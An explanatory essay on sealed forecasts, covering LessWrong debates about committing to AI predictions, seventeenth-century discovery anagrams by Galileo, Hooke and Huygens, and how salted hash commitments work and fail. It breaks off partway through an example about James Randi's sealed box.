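# Sealed Predictions: Committing to Confidential Forecasts and Scoring Them Later

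## What a sealed forecast is and what it is for

A sealed forecast is a prediction that its author fixes and dates, keeps secret, and publishes later so that other people can check it. At first the public sees only a commitment, such as an envelope, an anagram or a string of characters computed from the text, which ties the author to one wording. In the opening, the author publishes that wording and anything else people need to check it against the commitment. Astronomers sealed discoveries this way in the seventeenth century, and some people who make predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) do it today.

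A sealed forecast is useful when someone has a view about the future and a reason not to publish it. The view may contain dangerous information, a competitor may be able to profit from it, or publishing it may change the outcome, as when a regulator predicts that a bank will fail and causes a run that makes it fail. The forecaster would still like credit for being right. But if they say only that they know something, outsiders have no grounds to believe or dismiss the claim, and after the event anyone can claim to have predicted it.

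### Kokotajlo's question

In 2022 Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI progress, asked on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, *Is there a convenient way to make “sealed” predictions?* Many people in his community, he wrote, claimed to have ideas for building artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities) but regarded those ideas as infohazards, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm. He wanted them to register the ideas publicly in encrypted form. If the ideas proved right, they could release the key and get the credit. Kokotajlo knew that existing encryption software could already do this, but he wanted a forum feature that took no effort to use and, ideally, decrypted each prediction automatically after a set number of years. He also asked whether this was a bad idea, since people might not trust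 the privacy enough to use it and someone would have to keep the key safe.

Quintin Pope recommended posting a hash, a short fingerprint of the text that nobody can feasibly turn back into the text, and adding random characters to the text first so that nobody could guess it. Others agreed that this was simple and worked. Kokotajlo accepted the answer, though he noted that a careful user would have to copy a long random string onto paper and store it away from any computer on the internet. One commenter proposed writing the hash into the Bitcoin blockchain, so that nobody would have to trust the forum's own servers. Another doubted the ways of making a prediction unlock itself, because a lock that opens only after a long computation would tie up a powerful processor for hours or days, and a key split among several holders would be open to collusion and bribery. Someone also favored the old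 method of mailing yourself a letter and using the postmark as proof of the date.

The letter drew the sharpest objections. Other people cannot easily tell whether the sender opened the envelope in the meantime, and a cheat could mail ten letters with different predictions and burn nine of them. Hashes do not prevent the second trick. One commenter warned that forecasters who want credit must show that they did not seal every possible prediction and later reveal the right one, and suggested publishing some description of each sealed text. Most of the thread was about how to keep a prediction secret, but better cryptography does little to show whether a revealed prediction deserves credit.

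Kokotajlo's question also did not distinguish secret ideas from secret predictions, and an idea can sometimes be proved sound immediately. In spring 2026 a team at Google found a way for a future quantum computer to break a widely used form of encryption with fewer resources. Aaronson reported in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that the team withheld the design and released a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets readers verify that the design exists without seeing it. A forecast cannot be proved this way because the event that would confirm it has not happened yet.

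The Google case gives anyone who seals something dangerous two reasons for caution. First, Aaronson doubted that the secrecy would help for long, since rivals who know that a better design exists may soon find it themselves. A sealed idea with too informative a label has the same problem. Second, a good seal is no evidence that the secrecy is justified. Aaronson had compared the episode to the physicists who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a chain reaction needs and did not publish. The security experts he most respects pushed back hard, telling him that their field had decades of experience with the question and that the answer was to publish.

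### Probability forecasts and how they resolve

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70 percent chance that a named bill becomes law by the end of the year. Resolving the forecast means deciding, once the date has passed, whether the event happened, using written rules called resolution criteria. A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a 70 percent forecast was good, because events with a 30 percent chance happen often. Many forecasts together provide a better test, because when a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, about seven in ten of them happen.

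The blogger Scott Alexander used to do this publicly every year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2021), he listed more than a hundred predictions, nearly all about what would be true by 1 January 2022, to find out how well his confidence matched his knowledge. When he scored the previous year's list in Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions*, he had to discard some items because they proved confusing or depended on a condition that was never met. He also blacked out predictions about his private life and the lives of people close to him. These redactions hide the text without binding him to it, so readers have to take his word for what he predicted. He could have solved this by printing a commitment in place of each hidden prediction.

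Many people who talk about the future never commit to forecasts that can be scored. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, an essay that Jotto999 (2022) posted on LessWrong, begins with an imaginary financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be near, adds that nobody can predict recessions, and takes credit every time the market falls. The pundit's reputation survives whatever happens, because each fall seems to confirm the warning and quiet years don't count against it. For Jotto999, a real track record requires forecasts that are registered in advance, worded so clearly that people agree on whether the event happened, stated with probabilities, and numerous enough to rule out luck or cherry-picking. The pundit also misses out on feedback. Someone who never tests their intuitions can't learn that those intuitions are poor, and Jotto999 cites the psychologist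 Philip Tetlock's finding that people get better at stating probabilities with practice.

The essay's real target was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who had mocked the forecasters on Metaculus (a website that collects and scores the public's predictions) for being slow to update about AGI, without submitting numbers of his own. Kokotajlo thought the essay's criticism was unfair as first worded, and Jotto999 changed it to say that Yudkowsky had "implied" a great track record rather than "claimed" one. In making his objection, Kokotajlo also said he believed his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical Metaculus forecast on the subject, but that he had little record to show for it and thought it reasonable for outsiders to defer to Metaculus over him.

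Secrecy is only part of the difficulty, as another exchange under the essay showed. Yudkowsky had said that events had supported his views more than those of the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in an old public debate over whether AI would surge ahead suddenly. Zack Davis, a commenter, pointed to a prediction of Hanson's that language models seem to have refuted. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought Yudkowsky had done better on some questions but looked bad on others, above all on the idea that a small group could quickly take over the world with AI. They could all read the full debate, but they disagreed about the score because neither debater had written down what would count as winning, and a sealed forecast that vague would be useless when opened.

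Yudkowsky had given two reasons for not naming years. He feared that probabilities put into words would be worse than his intuitions, and he worried that talk of timelines harms people's mental health. Jotto999 was "not buying speculative infohazard arguments" of this kind. Nobody can be upset by a forecast that is still sealed, so the worry about harm is hardly a reason not to seal one. The numbers might still be bad, and scoring them is the way to find out.

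### Forecaster, audience and custodian

Suppose a company plans to put a new app on sale by 30 September, and in March one of its engineers thinks it will be late. Saying so would sour her relations with the team and might change the outcome, because managers could drop features to meet the date. So she writes, "I give an 80 percent chance that members of the public will not be able to buy the app by midnight on 30 September." She seals the page in an envelope and hands it to a colleague in the legal department, who signs and dates the flap and tells the team that an envelope about the launch exists. The engineer is the forecaster, the team is the audience, and the colleague is the custodian, a third party who holds the sealed text or the key to it.

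On 1 October the colleague opens the envelope in front of everyone. By then two hundred invited testers have the app, but nobody can buy it. Someone objects that the app has launched, but the forecast's wording makes clear that the event to which she gave 80 percent has occurred. The team now has good reason to think that she held this view in March. It does not know whether she is a good forecaster, since one success at 80 percent is weak evidence. It also does not know whether she gave someone else a second envelope with the opposite prediction.

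A forecaster who posts a hash doesn't need a custodian, but nobody else can open the forecast if she loses the text or no longer cares to reveal it. *sealed predictions a solution* describes a web app that George, a pseudonymous developer, built to avoid this. A user enters a short public premise, a hidden claim and a date. The app displays the premise and a hash of the claim, then publishes the claim automatically when the date arrives. This makes George the custodian of everything on the site. He admits that he could decrypt claims early and that users have to trust him not to.

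### Six properties of a sealing scheme

A scheme that did everything its users could ask would have six properties:

- Hiding: nobody can learn the text from the commitment before the opening.
- Binding: the forecaster cannot open one commitment to two different texts.
- A proven date: the audience can verify that the commitment existed by a given day.
- Assured opening: the text comes out on schedule, whether or not the forecaster likes the result.
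- Completeness: the audience sees every forecast that the forecaster sealed, misses included.
- Scorability: the text gives an event, a deadline and a probability clearly enough for strangers to agree on the result.

Schemes often have some of these properties but not others. The engineer's envelope had good scorability but no completeness. On George's site, users cannot delete a claim after sealing it, so each account shows misses as well as hits, but a person with two accounts could still point people to the better one.

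The AI company Anthropic runs a much larger scheme, for software flaws instead of forecasts. Its models search open-source programs for security holes, and publishing a hole before the program's maintainers have had time to repair it would help attackers. Anthropic (2026) therefore lists a hash of each finding's details in a public ledger, which held 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, and names the program and the type of flaw only when the period for private repair ends. If the company withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list with a mark beside it, so the company cannot quietly remove an embarrassing finding. Anthropic takes the ledger's dates from its own records and warns that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash, so an outsider who wanted proof of a date would need an independent copy of the page from that time. The ledger includes only findings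 that the company has reported or plans to report, while the models had produced 37,966 candidates.

### Three uses

How much a missing property matters depends on why the forecaster wants the seal. One use is to claim priority by showing that you had an idea or expected an event before other people did. George quotes an example from January 2011, when a LessWrong user called Quirinus_Quirrell posted the hash of a prediction about a subject the user was not yet ready to raise. The user wanted to show later that the prediction had not just been obvious in hindsight, and to strengthen their commitment to writing an article about it. Opening a single forecast is enough to claim priority. Completeness hardly matters if the text is too specific to get right by luck, such as a working design for a machine, but it matters a great deal for a yes-or-no event, where a forecaster can seal both answers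 and open only the correct one.

Sealing can also keep forecasters independent of one another. David Johnston, who had a forecast on the Metaculus question that Yudkowsky mocked, wrote in a comment on Jotto999's essay that he tends to defer somewhat to the community's view. That may well improve his own forecast, but when everyone does it, the group's average contains less independent information than one would expect from the number of forecasters. If they all seal their forecasts and open them together, nobody can copy. The seal mainly has to hide the forecasts and bind forecasters to them, and it only has to last until the final participant has submitted, perhaps an afternoon.

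Building a track record is the most demanding use and requires all six properties. The audience needs many clear forecasts, with none missing, to judge how far to trust the forecaster's next view, even if the reasoning behind it stays hidden. The people in Kokotajlo's question could establish priority with one vindicated idea, but they would need a record to give outsiders a reason to listen to their next undisclosed one. Records on the subject come slowly. Kokotajlo remarked in 2022 that most of the AGI questions on Metaculus would not resolve for some years. Jotto999 thought this was no excuse for waiting. Forecasters can score themselves on AI questions that resolve within three years, and if they do badly, they have given nobody a reason to trust their forecasts for the next thirty years.

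## Hiding and binding: the anagrams of seventeenth-century science

A seventeenth-century scientist who was not ready to publish a finding could write it as a short sentence, usually in Latin, jumble the letters and send the anagram to other scholars. If someone else then announced the same finding, the scientist could unscramble the letters to show that he had been first. *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics*, an article from the British Society for the History of Mathematics, explains that patents and copyright were still too undeveloped to settle such disputes, and that the delay gave authors time to perfect their work. In the thirteenth century, Roger Bacon had already used anagrams to hide potentially dangerous findings, including a recipe for gunpowder, from the uneducated.

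### Two tests for a commitment

Hiding keeps the text from the audience, and binding holds the author to it. Both have strict tests. In the test for hiding, a rival receives two candidate texts and a commitment to one of them. If the rival can tell which one the author sealed, the commitment does not hide the text. Binding fails if the author can find even one pair of different texts that both match the commitment.

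In *From ciphers to confidentiality* (2012), the historian Mario Biagioli quotes an illustration of a good commitment. Alice writes a value on paper, locks it in a safe, gives the safe to Bob and keeps the key. Bob cannot read the value until Alice gives him the key, and Alice cannot change it because Bob has the safe.

Anyone can check a sentence against an anagram by counting letters, so for any pair of sentences, the anagram fails at either hiding or binding. If the sentences contain different letters, a rival who has thought of both can see which one fits. If they contain the same letters, the rival cannot tell which one was meant, but the author can later claim to have meant either. "Jones will beat Smith" and "Smith will beat Jones" have the same letters, so a forecaster who seals one of them as an anagram can claim success whoever wins.

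When a scheme turns texts into tokens by a fixed public rule, any two texts either give different tokens, so a rival can tell them apart, or give the same token, so the author can swap them. The author can avoid this by mixing something random and secret into the text first, as Quintin Pope advised Kokotajlo to do. The anagrams below contained nothing of the kind, so they were safe only as long as rivals did not think of the right sentence and authors did not look for another that fit the same letters.

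### Galileo's threefold planet and Kepler's moons

In July 1610 Galileo looked at Saturn through his telescope and saw what he took to be a large body with a smaller one on either side. Van Helden (1970), in *The Study of Saturn's Rings 1610-1675*, quotes the letter in which Galileo reported this to his patrons, the Medici family. He wanted them to know that nobody had observed it before him, but to keep it secret until he published. He sent other scholars, including the astronomer Johannes Kepler in Prague, only a 37-letter anagram: smaismrmilmepoetaleumibunenugttauiras.

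Kepler rearranged the letters into "Salve umbistineum geminatum Martia proles", a greeting to the twin children of Mars, and concluded that Galileo had found two Martian moons. He already expected Mars to have two because it lies between the Earth, which has one moon, and Jupiter, which astronomers then knew to have four. Biagioli points out that Kepler had published this idea a few months earlier and probably read the anagram to suit it. In England, Thomas Harriot tried to rearrange the letters into a statement about the Moon's shadow. In November, after hearing that the emperor wanted to know the answer, Galileo gave it: "Altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi", meaning that he had observed the highest planet to be threefold.

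Kepler's sentence uses the same 37 letters as Galileo's if u and v count as one letter, as they did in the Latin of the time. *Galileo's Anagrams and the Moons of Mars*, on the website MathPages, describes it as one letter off. Kepler's Latin is strained, but he had unintentionally shown that the anagram did not bind Galileo. If someone else had announced two moons of Mars that autumn, Galileo could have presented Kepler's sentence as the solution to his anagram and claimed the discovery.

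Kepler's reading turned out to be true when Asaph Hall discovered two moons of Mars in 1877. Galileo's anagram was good evidence of what he had claimed in 1610, but the claim was wrong, because the two bodies he reported beside Saturn were its ring. In 1612 the ring turned edge-on to the Earth, the bodies disappeared from view, and Galileo wondered in print whether Saturn had devoured his children.

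Galileo sent a second anagram on 11 December 1610, with the letters arranged into a readable Latin sentence, "Haec immatura a me iam frustra leguntur", a complaint about trying something in vain too early. An o and a y were left over. Kepler begged him for the solution, and on 1 January 1611 Galileo supplied it. It read "Cynthiae figuras aemulatur mater amorum", or "the mother of loves imitates the shapes of Cynthia", meaning that Venus has phases like the Moon's. This was strong evidence that Venus circles the Sun. A decoy sentence leads rivals away from the subject, though it also gives them more to interpret. *The Anatomy of Galileo's Anagram* (2024) connects even the leftover o and y with an analogy between telescopes, musical instruments and human anatomy.

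### Hooke's fourteen letters

Robert Hooke, an English experimenter and inventor, used anagrams during a quarrel. In January 1675 Christiaan Huygens, the leading Dutch scientist, sent an anagram describing a new spring-driven watch to Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society in London, and explained it three weeks later. That October Hooke published a book on astronomical instruments with a last-minute appendix attacking Oldenburg and, less directly, Huygens. At the end he listed some of his own discoveries, four of them as anagrams. According to BSHM, he had come to distrust the Society's register of discoveries, and printing the anagrams let him bypass it.

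Hooke put the letters in alphabetical order, which removed all information about their original order. Under the heading "The true theory of elasticity or Springness" he printed ceiiinosssttuu. The solution was "ut tensio, sic vis" ("as the extension, so the force"). This means that a spring stretched twice as far pulls back twice as hard, a rule now called Hooke's law.

With "vis" spelled in the modern way, the sentence has fourteen letters: three i's, three s's, two t's and six letters that occur once. Fourteen different letters could stand in 14! (that is, 14 × 13 × 12 and so on down to 1) orders. Exchanging one i for another changes nothing, so the repeated letters reduce the total:

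14! / (3! × 3! × 2!) = 87,178,291,200 / 72 = 1,210,809,600

Hooke printed u for v, which makes two u's and halves the number of possible orders from 1,210,809,600 to 605,404,800. At one order per second, trying all the orders in the larger set would take about 38 years.

A rival with a good guess had an easier way to solve Hooke's anagram. The heading named the subject, so someone who already suspected that force grows in proportion to stretching could write the rule in the most obvious Latin and count the letters. A wrong guess would waste only a minute. A match would be convincing because the rival had chosen the sentence before comparing it with the letters, whereas Kepler had built his sentence out of them. The same method works on Hooke's next anagram, cdeiinnoopsssttuu, which he headed "A new Sort of Philosophical-Scales". A reader who knows the first answer might try "ut pondus, sic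 tensio" (as the weight, so the extension), which matches all seventeen letters.

Huygens later turned this weakness to his advantage. In October 1690, he and the German mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz were both working on the curve of a hanging chain. Huygens sent Leibniz his solution in a deliberately easy cipher, which gave the first letter of each word and some equations, reasoning that someone who had the solution could read it. Leibniz read it at once and replied within days that their results largely agreed but differed in a plus or minus sign. Huygens kept asking for a cipher in return but never got one, so Leibniz saw his rival's work without committing himself to anything.

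Hooke's anagram was no more binding. Its fourteen letters also spell "ut vis, sic tensio" (as the force, so the extension), although this reversed sentence states the same law. He published the solutions to two of the four anagrams in later books but never published the other two. One of those contained his rule that the ideal arch should have the shape of a hanging chain turned upside down, which stayed hidden for decades.

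### Huygens, Wallis and the moon of Saturn

The clearest abuse of an anagram began as a private joke. On 25 March 1655 Huygens discovered the moon of Saturn now called Titan. According to *Huygens and Titan, Saturn's moon* (2012), a page from the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW), he wanted to secure his claim while he went on observing. In June he wrote to several scholars, including the Oxford mathematician John Wallis. The letter, printed in Huygens's *Oeuvres complètes. Tome I. Correspondance 1638-1656*, contains a line from the Roman poet Ovid about bringing distant stars closer to our eyes, "Admovere oculis distantia sidera nostris", followed by VVVVVVVCCCRRHNBQX. Huygens asked Wallis to share it with his colleague Seth Ward, so that Ward too could testify, if necessary, that nobody had seen the thing before.

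Ovid's line and the seventeen extra letters together make the 53 letters of "Saturno luna sua circunducitur diebus sexdecim horis quatuor", which means that Saturn's moon goes around it in sixteen days and four hours. But Van Helden reports that Wallis guessed from the wording of Ovid's line that the discovery concerned Saturn. Wallis knew that two English observers, Christopher Wren and Paul Neile, had been watching the planet for some time, and thought they might have found the same thing.

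Wallis therefore answered in July with his own anagram, which he said contained an astronomical discovery made in England. He had in fact just chosen a useful collection of letters, with no message in them, and waited.

In March 1656 Huygens announced the moon and gave Wallis the solution. Wallis then "solved" his own anagram in a letter to Huygens that April. He said the Latin meant that Saturn's companion moves like a moon and completes its circuit in sixteen days, that the English had lately seen new shapes of Saturn, and that they hoped for more. Huygens had by now found that the four extra hours in his period were a mistake, and Wallis observed that the corrected period agreed with the English one. The fake discovery therefore gave a more accurate period than the genuine one Huygens had sealed. Wallis's solution runs to 120 letters, which gave him plenty of material to work with.

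Wallis confessed on 1 January 1659. He said one of his reasons had been to protect any claim that Wren and Neile might have. They had seen the moon more than once without realizing what it was. In a later letter, printed in Huygens's *Oeuvres complètes. Tome II. Correspondance 1657-1659*, Wallis added that only a few friends had known about the joke and that the English had always been ready to credit Huygens with the discovery. He wrote that he would have reassured Huygens long before if a letter had not gone missing.

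Huygens lost nothing in the end, but witnesses to the date of Wallis's anagram would not have helped him. The date was genuine, because Wallis had sent the anagram before he learned the answer. An honest anagram from Wren and Neile would have looked much the same. The matter was settled only when Wallis confessed, and a less candid man could have gone on claiming that England shared the credit for discovering Titan.

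### Sealing a guess before the evidence arrives

Huygens ended his pamphlet on Titan, dated 5 March 1656, with another anagram, this time with its letters in alphabetical order. The solution described a thin, flat ring around Saturn that nowhere touches the planet and is tilted to the ecliptic, the plane of the Earth's orbit. Huygens had never seen anything that looked like a ring. As Van Helden reconstructs it, he had observed two narrow arms in 1655, and by January 1656 even those had disappeared. He inferred the ring by reasoning that if Saturn turns quickly on its axis, and the matter around it turns too, then anything that looks the same from night to night must be symmetrical around that axis.

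This is the anagram most like a sealed forecast, because the theory it hid implied how Saturn would look in the years ahead. In the same pamphlet, Huygens openly predicted that Saturn's arms would return before the end of April. They were still missing in June, when Saturn became too close to the Sun to observe, and astronomers did not see them again until October. In July he admitted to the astronomer Johannes Hevelius in a letter that the year's observations agreed less exactly with his hypothesis than he had expected, and that this was why he had not hurried his treatise.

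He also spent much of the following period working on the pendulum clock. In December 1657 he told the French astronomer Ismaël Boulliau, who already knew the theory under a promise of secrecy, that he had just seen Saturn in exactly the form he had predicted. In March 1658 Huygens sent the solution to the poet Jean Chapelain in Paris, who soon read it to a gathering of more than forty people, and in 1659 he published it in a book.

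KNAW's *Huygens' discovery of a ring around Saturn* (2012) describes the anagram as a way for Huygens to wait until he was sure he was right. If he had been wrong about the ring, he could have left the anagram unexplained. That would have been awkward, because he had promised a full account of Saturn and readers were waiting for it. In August 1656 Wallis wrote to him that nobody in England had yet heard the solution. But only his readers' expectations pressed him to reveal it, and Hooke's unexplained anagrams show how weak that pressure could be.

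Biagioli sees a more troubling possibility in Galileo's anagram about Venus. If Galileo had sent it before he finished his observations, and a competitor had then announced the phases, Galileo could have revealed its solution and claimed the discovery as his own. Biagioli considers this, in a sense, well-concealed plagiarism. The recipients could not have noticed, because their role was to witness the date, not to judge the work, and they did not need to understand astronomy. BSHM quotes Biagioli's description of a printed anagram as "a claim of having a claim".

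That is a serious fault in a system meant to credit discoveries to the people who made them. But a forecaster is supposed to seal a guess before the evidence arrives. For forecasts, it matters whether the failed guesses are revealed too, and an anagram cannot ensure that.

Isaac Newton used an anagram to seal a problem without a method for solving it, which is even less than a guess. The anagram, in a letter that Oldenburg forwarded to Leibniz in May 1677, hid a Latin sentence, which Biagioli gives with a translation. The sentence states the central problem of calculus, which is to start from an equation that relates changing quantities, which Newton called fluents, and find their rates of change, or fluxions, and to do the same in reverse. Once revealed, the sentence could prove that Newton had claimed by 1677 that he could solve this problem, but a reader would need his other papers to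 find out whether he could.

### The rules of 1668

In 1668 Wallis, who knew better than most how easily a cipher could be given a meaning its author had not intended, called for an international standard to prevent this. BSHM reports that Huygens had already suggested rules for anagrams, with the Royal Society as witness. Under these rules, an anagram should have no more than sixty letters, and could be in English or Latin and in two or three lines or separate sections.

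Limiting an anagram's length makes it more binding. With the 23-letter Latin alphabet, the count of each letter fully describes an anagram. Going from 60 letters to 120 multiplies the number of possible sets of counts by about 700,000. The number of meaningful texts grows much faster, because any two 60-letter statements can be joined into a 120-letter one, so doubling the length at least squares their number. On average, therefore, far more meaningful texts fit each anagram at 120 letters than at 60. Wallis's invented discovery was twice the proposed limit, and Huygens's sentence about the ring, at 62 letters, was slightly over it.

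Dividing an anagram into sections also ties the author more tightly to one sentence, but like any clue that does so, it gives a rival more information about that sentence. If Hooke had given the letters of "ut tensio" and "sic vis" separately, he could not later have claimed that they spelled "ut vis, sic tensio", because the letters of "vis" would have been in the wrong section. But the number of possible orders for a codebreaker to search would also have fallen from 1,210,809,600 to 20,160 × 180 = 3,628,800.

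Huygens used the system in February 1669, when he sent the Royal Society an anagram about lenses. He wrote it as a table of how many times each letter occurred, from five a's to one y. The 41 letters stood for the claim that a lens made of two others can imitate a hyperbolic one. In September he sent fourteen more anagrams. According to the Society's catalogue entry for *Anagrammata propositionum XIV*, he wanted the Society to keep them to secure his priority, and the members heard them read on 21 October. In the heading, which the Society has transcribed, Huygens promises to explain them at the first opportunity.

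A respected society made a good witness, but publicity was also risky. Biagioli notes that sending an anagram to more people strengthened the evidence of its date but increased the chance that one of them would solve it. He doubts that such a person would have been a plagiarist in the ordinary sense, because the recipient had not asked for the puzzle and sending one invites people to solve it.

### Why scientists gave up anagrams

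Anagrams were a curiosity by 1847, when the Scottish physicist David Brewster looked back on them in a review article. He objected that many discoveries were too complicated to express properly in a string of transposed letters, and that a single letter added or left out could change or destroy the meaning.

Such mistakes were fairly common. In 1691 the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli hid his result on the shape of a bent elastic beam in a cipher that moved successive letters forward by one, three and six places in the alphabet. The cipher kept the letters in order, which left much less room for an invented solution, but the printed text had one letter missing and two wrong. Nobody solved it before Bernoulli published the key in 1694. The notes to Biagioli's article print Hooke's anagram as ceiiinosssttu, one u short, so "ut tensio, sic vis" no longer fits. A misprint can make an honest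 author look like a cheat, but if readers overlook a wrong letter or two, a real cheat has more sentences to pass off as the solution.

Brewster thought that scientists had seldom, if ever, used anagrams to protect discoveries since the seventeenth century, and Biagioli found no later examples in a preliminary search. Ciphers appear in the letters of the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, but the one BSHM describes in detail conceals a passage from Julius Caesar rather than a discovery. By then scientists had the simpler option of writing out a discovery in full in a sealed note and depositing it with an academy.

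Attitudes to secrecy were also changing, as the dispute in Brewster's article shows. The English mathematician John Couch Adams had calculated where an unknown planet should be and told several people in Cambridge, as well as the Astronomer Royal. His French rival Urbain Le Verrier published a prediction, and astronomers found the planet, Neptune. Brewster defended Adams with an argument from patent law, under which telling two people about an invention could count as making it public. He added that Adams would have had a good claim even if he had spoken only in confidence. The French physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot disagreed, telling Adams that the discovery belonged to the man who had "proclaimed and published it to all". By that standard, even a perfectly sealed prediction would not have given Adams a claim to the discovery.

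## How a hash commitment works and how it can fail

A forecaster today can seal a text with a hash function, a public procedure that turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the text's hash. SHA-256, for example, produces 256 bits (zeros and ones), which software displays as 64 characters. Unlike an anagram, which contains every letter of the hidden sentence, a hash keeps nothing recognizable. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

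Any computer can calculate a text's hash in far less than a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its hash. Nobody knows of two texts with the same SHA-256 hash either, though such pairs must exist because there are only 2^256 possible hashes (256 twos multiplied together) and no limit to the number of texts. A hash commitment depends on nobody being able to find such a pair.

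### Committing and opening

The engineer who expected her company's app to be late could have used a hash instead of an envelope:

1. She types her one-sentence forecast into a plain text file.
2. Her computer draws a salt, which is a long random string, and she pastes it onto the next line.
3. She computes the hash of the whole file and posts it where her team can see it, along with the name of the hash function.
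4. She keeps the file somewhere private.
5. On 1 October she publishes the file, salt included. Anyone on the team can run the same function on it and compare the result with the string she posted.

The forecaster has to keep the original file, not just the words. If she retypes her prediction with an extra space or a curly quotation mark, she gets a different hash and looks like a cheat. A misprint in an anagram could make an honest author look dishonest in the same way.

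She also has to make clear where the forecast ends and the salt begins. Suppose a colleague writes "My probability, in percent, is 7" and adds a salt that starts with a 5, with nothing in between. After the event, he can claim that the salt started one character later and that his forecast was 75 percent. The hash will still match because he has not changed the string. A line break between the forecast and the salt, or a salt of an agreed length, prevents this.

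A hash also removes Brewster's objection that many discoveries were too complicated for an anagram. The hash of a fifty-page scenario is the same length as the hash of one sentence, so a forecaster can define every term.

### The formal definitions

Cryptographers describe a commitment scheme as three procedures. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) sets them out for a system that lets a buyer judge a dataset before seeing it. Setup fixes the public rules, such as the hash function and the file format. Commit takes a message m and produces a commitment c and a random value r. In a hash commitment, r is the salt and c = H(m ‖ r), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". Open takes c, m and r, and returns 1 if c matches m and r, and 0 otherwise.

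The test for hiding that anagrams failed becomes a guessing game. A curious reader picks two messages of equal length, the forecaster commits to one of them at random, and the reader guesses which. Blind guessing succeeds half the time. The scheme is computationally hiding if, for every reader with a realistic amount of computing power,

|Pr[the reader guesses right] − 1/2| is negligible.

In the test for binding, the forecaster is the opponent. She wins if she can produce one commitment c and two openings, (m, r) and (m′, r′), with different messages m and m′, such that Open returns 1 for both. The scheme is computationally binding if

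Pr[the forecaster wins] is negligible

for every forecaster with a realistic amount of computing power. Both definitions depend on a number λ, the security parameter, which might be the length of the salt in bits. "Realistic" means that the opponent's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. "Negligible" means that the probability shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ² or one over any other fixed power.

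An unsalted hash fails the hiding test as quickly as an anagram does, because the reader can hash both messages and see which result matches the published hash. A secret salt prevents this because the reader doesn't know the full input to hash.

Taken literally, the binding definition excludes SHA-256, because collisions (pairs of texts with the same hash) exist, and so a short program that prints one must also exist, although nobody knows how to write it. Theorists avoid this problem by having Setup pick a function at random from a large family. In practice, people use one standard function and rely on the fact that nobody has found a collision for it.

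### Reversing a hash and finding a collision

A hash function is preimage resistant if nobody given only a hash can feasibly find a text that produces it. It is collision resistant if nobody can feasibly find any two different texts with the same hash. Finding a collision is much easier than reversing a hash, because the attacker chooses both texts and does not have to match a particular hash.

For a hash of n bits, someone trying texts at random needs about 2^n attempts to match a given hash but only about 2^(n/2) to find a collision. Finding a collision takes fewer attempts because k texts form about k²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2^n chance of matching. The same arithmetic makes it more likely than not that two people in a group of 23 share a birthday, although few such groups contain anyone who shares yours. A 128-bit hash therefore gives only 64 bits of protection against collisions.

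Binding requires collision resistance because the forecaster writes her own texts and could search for any two with the same hash. An outsider who wanted to replace her text would have a harder task, because he would have to find another text with the same hash as the one she had already chosen. A hash function that prevents this is called second-preimage resistant.

Hiding requires more than preimage resistance. If a function printed the first letter of a text and then a strong hash of the rest, nobody could recover the whole text, but a reader could tell "Yes, the bill will pass" from "No, the bill will fail". A hash commitment hides the text only if the hash of a text with an unknown salt looks like random characters. Cryptographers expect SHA-256 to behave this way but have not proved it.

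### Guessing an unsalted forecast

Even a perfect hash function cannot hide a text that a reader can guess. Suppose a forecaster posts the hash of "The probability of X by 2030 is NN%", with a whole number in place of NN and no salt. A reader can hash all 101 versions of the sentence, from 0 to 100 percent, and see which one matches. At a modest million hashes per second, this takes about a ten-thousandth of a second. A reader who does not know the exact wording can try a million phrasings with all 101 numbers in under two minutes.

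In November 2026, Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed on an unpublished cryptography paper from Anthropic, publicly posted a hash of its title so that he could prove later that he had known it. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that Michael DeBono then used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to try every plausible title until one matched. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi writes that the hash was unsalted and posted on a Sunday. DeBono had the title by 7:10 the next morning.

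The title was sixteen words long and highly technical, so its length gave little protection against someone who knew the field and could generate guesses by machine. The hash function was not at fault. According to The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026), the posted string was a SHA3-256 hash, from the newest family of standard functions, and the news site got the same result when it hashed the guessed title. (The Block credits the original hash to another cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi, but Aaronson and thezvi both name Hoskinson.) DeBono's title would have been one more rumor about the paper if the hash had not let everyone see that he was right. An unsalted hash of a guessable text is therefore worse than publishing nothing, because it confirms the correct guess.

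A salt of 128 random bits, which takes up 32 characters, prevents this. The reader now has to guess the salt along with the sentence, and there are 2^128 possible salts. A billion good graphics cards, each computing about ten billion hashes a second, would need about a trillion years to try every salt with just one of the 101 sentences. A large quantum computer could in principle do the search in about 2^64 steps, so someone sealing a text for decades might prefer a 256-bit salt, which takes up 64 characters.

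The salt has to come from a proper random generator, since a birthday or a favorite phrase is as easy to guess as a forecast. Each forecast also needs its own salt, because opening one commitment reveals its salt, and readers can then guess the forecasts in any others that share it. The salt must stay secret until the forecaster opens the commitment. Websites that store hashed passwords, by contrast, usually keep the salts next to the hashes, because those salts only have to stop an attacker from working on every password at once.

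### James Randi's sealed box

In 2007 the foundation of the magician James Randi, which offered a million dollars for proof of supernatural powers, invited psychics to describe an object in a sealed box at its office in Florida. The cryptographer Matt Blaze, in *James Randi owes me a million dollars*, explains why this called for a commitment. The foundation had to stop cheats from learning the contents by ordinary means, and the psychics needed an assurance that it would not switch the object if one of them was right. Randi published a code for the contents:

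0679 4388 66/27 5 -14

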